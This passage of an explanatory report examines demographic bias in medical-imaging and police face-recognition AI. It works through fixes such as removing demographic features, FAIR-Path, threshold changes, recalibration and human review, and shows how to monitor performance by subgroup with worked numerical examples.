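Removing the information narrowed the gaps for younger patients but lowered AUC by 0.01 to 0.02. With BiomedCLIP, it also moved the oldest patients from slightly fewer missed diagnoses than the comparison group to slightly more. The networks had probably used youth as a sign of health and old age as a sign of disease, so without that information they would miss disease in fewer young patients and more old ones.

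The gap between Black and White patients also shrank with BiomedCLIP, from 9.5 to 4.4 points, but the change could have been due to chance. With RAD-DINO, the gap barely changed. A more complex network could still identify patients' sex from the RAD-DINO features almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.994, so the removal was incomplete. Askari and Golnari fitted the removal method on both training and test patients, so a hospital may not get equally good results on new patients.

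Removing demographic information can also have almost no effect. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* studied a model that uses pathology reports to identify where a cancer began. Few of the features it relied on also predicted race. Removing those that did changed the model's scores for White, Black and Asian patients by at most 1.1 percentage points.

*Drop the shortcuts* reports that altering training images to make demographic traits harder to detect can improve fairness. Large general-purpose models have not closed these gaps by themselves. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested one on five collections of chest X-rays and found larger gaps between demographic groups than in radiologists' readings. The model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients.

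### Cancer slides

AI models can sometimes tell a patient's race or sex from a tissue slide, which pathologists normally can't do. In December 2025, a team led by Kun-Hsing Yu at Harvard Medical School published tests of four pathology models on slides covering 20 types of cancer. The models' accuracy differed between demographic groups in about 29% of diagnostic tasks, according to the school's own account (Caruso, *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples*). The models had trouble distinguishing types of lung cancer in African American and male patients, for example, and types of breast cancer in younger patients.

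Yu's team found three likely causes. Some groups supplied fewer slides, but gaps sometimes remained when the numbers were similar. Some cancers are also more common in certain groups, which gives a model more examples to learn from in those groups. Finally, the models seemed to detect the effects of genetic mutations and use them as a sign of a particular cancer, which works less well in groups where those mutations are rarer.

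The team's correction, FAIR-Path, uses contrastive learning to train a model to emphasize differences between types of cancer and play down differences between demographic groups. The model should therefore produce similar features for two patients with the same type of lung cancer, even if one is Black and the other White, and different features for patients with different types.

Caruso reports that FAIR-Path reduced the disparities by around 88%. A later review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, gives the reduction as "up to 88.5%", which would make it the best result rather than a typical one. Either way, the size of the effect is promising, especially since FAIR-Path didn't require a balanced set of training slides. Better features may also help before any correction. Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation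 Models* reports that larger models trained on more detailed information partly reduced such gaps.

Given the experience with chest X-rays, it is important to know whether FAIR-Path's improvement holds at other hospitals. Yu's team is now working with institutions in several countries to study bias where patients and laboratory practices differ.

### When a gap closes because one group does worse

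A gap can shrink because the model improves for the group it served badly or because it gets worse for the group it served well, so a percentage reduction doesn't show whether anyone benefited. Researchers call the second case levelling down, and Yang and colleagues warn that forcing error rates to be equal often causes it.

Suppose a test includes 900 ill people from group A and 100 from group B, and developers retrain the model to narrow the performance gap between the groups.

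| | Original model | Retrained model | Change in cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, group A | 90% | 78% | −108 |
| Sensitivity, group B | 70% | 73% | +3 |
| Gap | 20 points | 5 points | |

Retraining shrank the gap by three quarters, but 12 of the 15 points came from worse performance in group A. The retrained model catches 3 more cases in group B but misses 108 more in group A. Reporting only the gap would make the retraining look like a success.

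To detect levelling down, testers should run both models on the same patients and report each model's results by group. They should look at false positives as well as sensitivity, since group A may have received fewer false alarms in exchange for the missed cases. If group A's AUC is unchanged, the loss may come only from the threshold, which developers can change after training. If the AUC has fallen, the model itself has become worse for that group.

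Testing both models on the same patients also makes it easier to tell whether a change is real, because only the patients on whom the models disagree affect the result. Suppose that in group B the retrained model catches 8 people the original missed and misses 5 the original caught. The net gain of 3 has a standard error of about √(8 + 5), or 3.6, so it could easily be due to chance. If in group A the retrained model catches 22 people the original missed and misses 130 the original caught, the net loss of 108 has a standard error of about 12 and is almost certainly real. The test would show that retraining harmed group A, but not that it helped group B.

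Levelling down is sometimes avoidable. Balancing the dementia data by housing improved several models for both richer and poorer people. *Fairer AI in ophthalmology via implicit fairness learning* reports another example, a model that detects eye diseases in photographs of the retina. The researchers trained it to use the visible signs linked to each disease, without requiring equal results across groups. For most of the diseases, its diagnoses were both fairer and more accurate than those of a standard network.

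## What can be changed after training?

A hospital or police force usually can't retrain a system it has bought, but it can change how the system runs or buy a different one. It can move the decision threshold, adjust the scores to local data, take better pictures, refuse doubtful cases or ask people to check the results. Moving the threshold is quick, but it mostly exchanges one kind of error for another. Better pictures or a better model can reduce both kinds, but they take longer and cost more.

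### How British police raised a threshold and lowered it again

UK police forces search photographs of unknown suspects against about 19 million custody images in the Police National Database. They make around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test. The first draft findings of bias date from March 2024, according to *Police* (Jones, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament.

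Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports, based on internal documents, that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest the wrong person when the suspect was a woman, Black, or aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

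The operational argument for the lower threshold is that a search that returns nobody can't help solve a crime. The higher threshold would give police possible matches in 3,500 of 25,000 monthly searches, instead of 14,000. The council's lead for the database, quoted by DESIblitz, said it had gone back to the original threshold to protect the public from people who could cause harm. The council also reissued training and guidance, and says it is confident that these safeguards protect people from the bias.

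Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of face recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and that wrong matches also waste police time. Two police and crime commissioners concluded, in a statement for their association, the APCC, that police had begun using the technology without adequate safeguards. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only shortly before the test results came out in December 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

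The figures of 56% and 14% can't settle the argument, because they include every search that returned someone, right or wrong. The table shows two invented cases that fit both figures. Both cases assume that the lower threshold finds every suspect in the database and that the higher one returns no wrong people.

| Per 100 searches | 15 suspects are in the database | 50 suspects are in the database |
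|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold: right person found | 15 | 50 |
| Lower threshold: only wrong people | 41 | 6 |
| Higher threshold: right person found | 14 | 14 |
| Correct identifications lost | 1 | 36 |
| Searches with only wrong people avoided | 41 | 6 |

In the first case, almost all the leads the forces lost were false. At the higher threshold, they find 93% of the suspects who are in the database, close to the 92% that Cognitec's software found at 0.90 in the laboratory. False leads could also be this common, because the police database is about 100 times as large as the laboratory's reference set. In the second case, the forces lost most of their correct identifications, which could happen if security camera images score much lower than the laboratory's clear photographs. The forces could have found out which case was closer to the truth by checking what became of a sample of the leads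 they lost.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. But the Home Office's summary reports that, at the police's threshold, a search has an over 99% chance of finding a person who is in the database. The National Physical Laboratory's test reached that level only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, which suggests that police use one in that range. At 0.75, 38.5% of the laboratory's searches for Black women who weren't in the reference set returned somebody, compared with 3.2% for White women. If police use a threshold near 0.75, a gap of that size is hard to reconcile with the Home Office's description of the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

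UK police have probably not returned to the stricter threshold, since 74% of the 291,341 searches they made in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match. These figures come from CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a software seller's summary of an official inspection.

An operator can also cause problems by leaving a threshold at its default. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a test in which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran Amazon's Rekognition at its default threshold of 80%. The software wrongly matched mugshots to 28 members of Congress, a disproportionate number of whom were people of colour. Amazon replied that it recommended a threshold of 99% for police work and that the choice of mugshots might have biased the result. The ACLU answered that such an inaccurate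 default was dangerous.

### Separate thresholds for each group

A single high threshold loses correct identifications in every group, including those where false positives were already rare. Separate thresholds avoid the loss in those groups. If a police force used Cognitec's software at 0.80 for White suspects and 0.85 for Asian and Black suspects, the false positive rate for Black suspects on the laboratory's photographs would be 0.6%, instead of 5.5% at 0.80. The force would still find 98.7% of White suspects, compared with 96.9% if it used 0.85 for everyone.

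With a separate threshold for Black suspects, the force would find 96.8% of them instead of 99.2%, so some victims would wait longer for an arrest. Officers would also have to guess the ethnicity of an unknown person from a crime scene image, and would apply the wrong threshold if they guessed wrong.

The law is often a bigger obstacle. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests for different races or sexes, so a company like pymetrics couldn't use them to close its hiring gaps. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 treats less favourable treatment because of race as direct discrimination, even when the purpose is good. A White suspect whom police found only because of the lower threshold might claim direct discrimination. But doing nothing is also legally risky, because British public bodies must consider how their decisions affect equality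 between groups.

### Recalibrating on local data

A hospital can recalibrate a model by comparing its predictions with what happened to local patients. The usual method fits two numbers, a and b, to the local data:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Logistic recalibration replaces the log-odds of a predicted risk p, ln(p / (1 − p)), with *a* + *b* × ln(p / (1 − p)). Changing *a* raises or lowers everyone's predicted risk, and changing *b* makes the predictions more or less extreme. If *b* is positive, patients stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. Recalibration therefore can't fix a model that barely distinguishes cases from non-cases in some group.

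Recalibrating a model on all patients together can make its predictions worse for a small group. Suppose a model gives everyone at a hospital a 10% risk, but the true risk is 15% for the 9,000 patients in group A and 8% for the 1,000 in group B. Recalibration would raise everyone's prediction to the average risk, 14.3%. The error in group A would shrink from 5 percentage points to 0.7, while the error in group B would grow from 2 points to 6.3. A check on all the patients together would still show perfect calibration.

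The hospital could recalibrate predictions for group B separately, but only if it had enough data. With records for just 100 members, more than a third of local estimates would be further from the true 8% than the original prediction was. In *From bedside to bench*, Si, Collins and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that building separate models for subgroups could worsen health inequalities when samples are small and data are uneven. They advise deciding case by case. Separate models can work when the group is large enough, as Pfohl and colleagues found with income predictions in California.

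Fine-tuning goes further by continuing the model's training on local examples. It can improve how the model ranks patients by risk as well as the risk estimates themselves, but it needs more data. The result is in effect a new model, so the hospital has to repeat its subgroup tests.

### Better photographs

Better pictures can reduce errors without favouring any group. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the most accurate algorithm for matching mugshots missed about 1 match in 500, but it missed about 1 in 30 when comparing visa photographs with pictures from a kiosk. Adjustable cameras and uniform lighting should help most where poor image quality affects some groups more than others, as it does very tall people and people with dark skin in dim places.

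Poor photographs in the database can also cause false positives, because blurred pictures of different people may look alike. The federation reports that low-quality database images probably contributed to the false matches at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2* reports that a "sizeable portion" of the images Scottish police collected between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for forensic face recognition. The reviewers recommended improving the resolution of custody photographs before Scotland joins the new UK face-matching service. Higher resolution will help with future arrests, but police can't easily rephotograph everyone already in the database.

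Operators can correct some problems by hand, for example by marking the eyes in a photograph so the software can try again. In the Cognitec test, the laboratory rechecked 28 photographs with odd results, such as when the software couldn't find the eyes or had picked up a second face in the background. In the final results, the software failed to process only 1 of the 3,513 photographs of people in the reference set.

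### Declining to decide

A system can refer doubtful cases to a person. For example, a police force could accept matches that score above 0.90, reject those below 0.80 and refer everything in between. On the laboratory's photographs, this rule would have produced no false matches and missed only about 1% of suspects. The table shows how often the software would have referred a case, calculated from the laboratory's results at the two thresholds.

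| | Person in the reference set | Person not in the reference set |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Asian men | 0.6% | 5.3% |
| Black women | 9.3% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 15.9% | 0.4% |
| White women | 6.5% | 0.1% |
| White men | 8.3% | 0.0% |

Most of the refused cases involve Black people. If police searched equally often for each of the six groups, Black people would make up a third of the searches but 59% of the refusals among people in the reference set, and 55% among people who weren't in it. The software would look almost perfect on the cases it decided, while human reviewers would receive many difficult cases, mostly from one ethnic group.

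Whether this is unfair depends on what happens to the cases the system declines to decide. A patient whose scan goes to an experienced radiologist may get better care than one whose scan is cleared by a program, but a traveller who is repeatedly refused by passport gates has to queue for an officer each time. Operators should report how often the system declines to decide for each group and how accurate the final decisions are.

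Refusing doubtful cases doesn't prevent confident mistakes. The Essex system wrongly matched a passer-by to a missing child with a score of 75, far above its threshold of 55. People can also get around a refusal. The Federation of American Scientists describes a detective whose image of a suspect was too poor to produce a match. The detective thought the suspect looked like Woody Harrelson and searched with a photograph of the actor instead.

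### Does human review remove the problem?

The Home Office relies on human review to protect people from the bias in the Police National Database. A trained operator looks at the software's suggestions, then an investigating officer checks any match and looks for other evidence. These checks should prevent many mistakes, but they don't remove the differences between groups.

At a threshold of 0.80, 9.9% of searches for Black women who weren't in the reference set returned a wrong person, compared with 0.1% for White women. If reviewers rejected 90% of the wrong suggestions for both groups, the rates would fall to 0.99% and 0.01%. The gap would shrink by 90%, but the ratio would stay the same. To make the rates equal, reviewers would have to be much better at spotting mistakes about Black women than about White women. But the federation reports that people recognise faces of their own race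 more accurately than those of other races.

Reviewers also receive unusually difficult comparisons, because software that searches millions of faces returns the people who look most like the suspect. According to the federation, studies have found that people miss many of the software's errors, and that adding a less accurate human judgement can make the combined result worse than the software's alone. In the University of Washington's hiring experiment, people also tended to follow a biased system's suggestions.

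The federation counts at least nine wrongful arrests documented in the United States by March 2026 that followed a mistaken face recognition match. Most of the people arrested were Black. In each case, people had a chance to catch the mistake. Police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although video showed that the suspect wasn't pregnant. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after the software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded man. Police later admitted that they had improperly steered the victim towards identifying him. A white grandmother from Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail over a fraud in North Dakota, where she had never been.

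Written rules did not prevent the arrest of Trevis Williams in New York. The city's police send facial recognition searches to a specialist unit, which can reject poor images and must treat a match only as a lead. After the software returned Williams as a match, the victim picked him out of a set of photographs, even though he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described. Her choice was not separate evidence, because the software had selected him for his resemblance to the suspect.

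Nine cases are few compared with the number of searches. New York's police alone made 2,878 arrests from face recognition in their first five years of using it. But nine is a minimum and excludes people whom police questioned and released. According to Wilding and Boffey, British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from database searches by November 2025. That is weak evidence of safety, since CaraComp reports that the inspectors found officers relying too heavily on possible matches in some cases and forces failing to record some searches.

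Reviewers of face recognition matches are more useful when they check something other than the face. After face recognition identifies someone, Detroit's police must find corroborating evidence before they put that person in a line-up. A phone record or an alibi can expose a mistake that another look at two similar faces would not.

Medical evidence is more encouraging. The DeepHealth breast-screening system, which included a second specialist's review, raised cancer detection by similar proportions in each racial group. Those specialists were trained to read the images and looked for missed cancers, whereas police reviewers have to reject a suggestion that already looks convincing.

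### Replacing the model

A better model can reduce false positives without missing more people, which changing the threshold can't do. Idemia's algorithm, the planned replacement for Cognitec's, did so in the laboratory's test. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test says the department will monitor the new service's accuracy and fairness in use.

An earlier replacement shows why that is necessary. The Home Office updated the database's search algorithm in 2021, and its tests the next year found seven times as many correct matches. But the tests also showed that gaps between groups remained, with more false positives for women than for men and results that varied by race.

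Even the most accurate algorithm in NIST's one-to-one tests as of March 2025 produced 358 times as many false positives for West African women over 65 as for East European men aged 35 to 50. The Federation of American Scientists compared successive versions of leading products and found that some companies had greatly reduced the ratios between groups within two or three years, while others had made no progress or got worse. The chief scientist of one leading company told the federation that the difference between racial groups in practice is only a factor of about 1.5. A buyer can check such a claim by testing the exact version on its own photographs, at the threshold it plans to use.

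### Monitoring by subgroup

An operator who records each case's group, score and outcome can see whether performance changes after installation. Large changes in large groups show up quickly, but changes in small groups can take years to detect.

Suppose a breast-screening service examines 20,000 women a year and finds cancer in 8 of every 1,000. Its model catches 90% of cancers until a new scanner cuts this to 80%. The service needs about 85 cancers to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, which will take about six months across all its patients. In a group that makes up 5% of patients, it will see eight cancers a year, so detection will take more than ten years. Detecting a fall to 85% in that group would take about 39 years. The service will also have to wait for missed cancers to come to light.

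Twenty such services could pool their results and detect the larger fall in the small group within about six months, provided the scanner affected them all. A single service could also track measures that don't depend on a diagnosis, such as the share of women flagged. If that share doubled from 7% to 14% in the small group, about 130 exams, or seven weeks' work, would usually be enough to reveal it. The increase would be a reason to investigate but not proof of a fault, since the women's actual risk might have changed.

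Clustering can extend monitoring to groups that nobody has listed. Bissoto and colleagues found that it worked about as well with a general-purpose image model as with one trained on medical images. But frequent checks produce false alarms. A hospital that tested 15 clusters every month at the 5% significance level could expect about nine false alarms a year even if nothing had changed.

Some failures persist because nobody records them. The US Federal Trade Commission found that Rite Aid had no procedure for tracking false alerts or how its employees responded to them. As with the live cameras in Essex, even good records of police searches don't show when the system missed someone, so a force would also need to run regular test searches for people it knows are in the database.

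Monitoring also achieves little if nobody has to act on the results. The Home Office had evidence of uneven false positives in 2022, two years before police briefly raised the threshold. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (November 2026) proposes an independent body with powers to monitor how police use face recognition and enforce standards.
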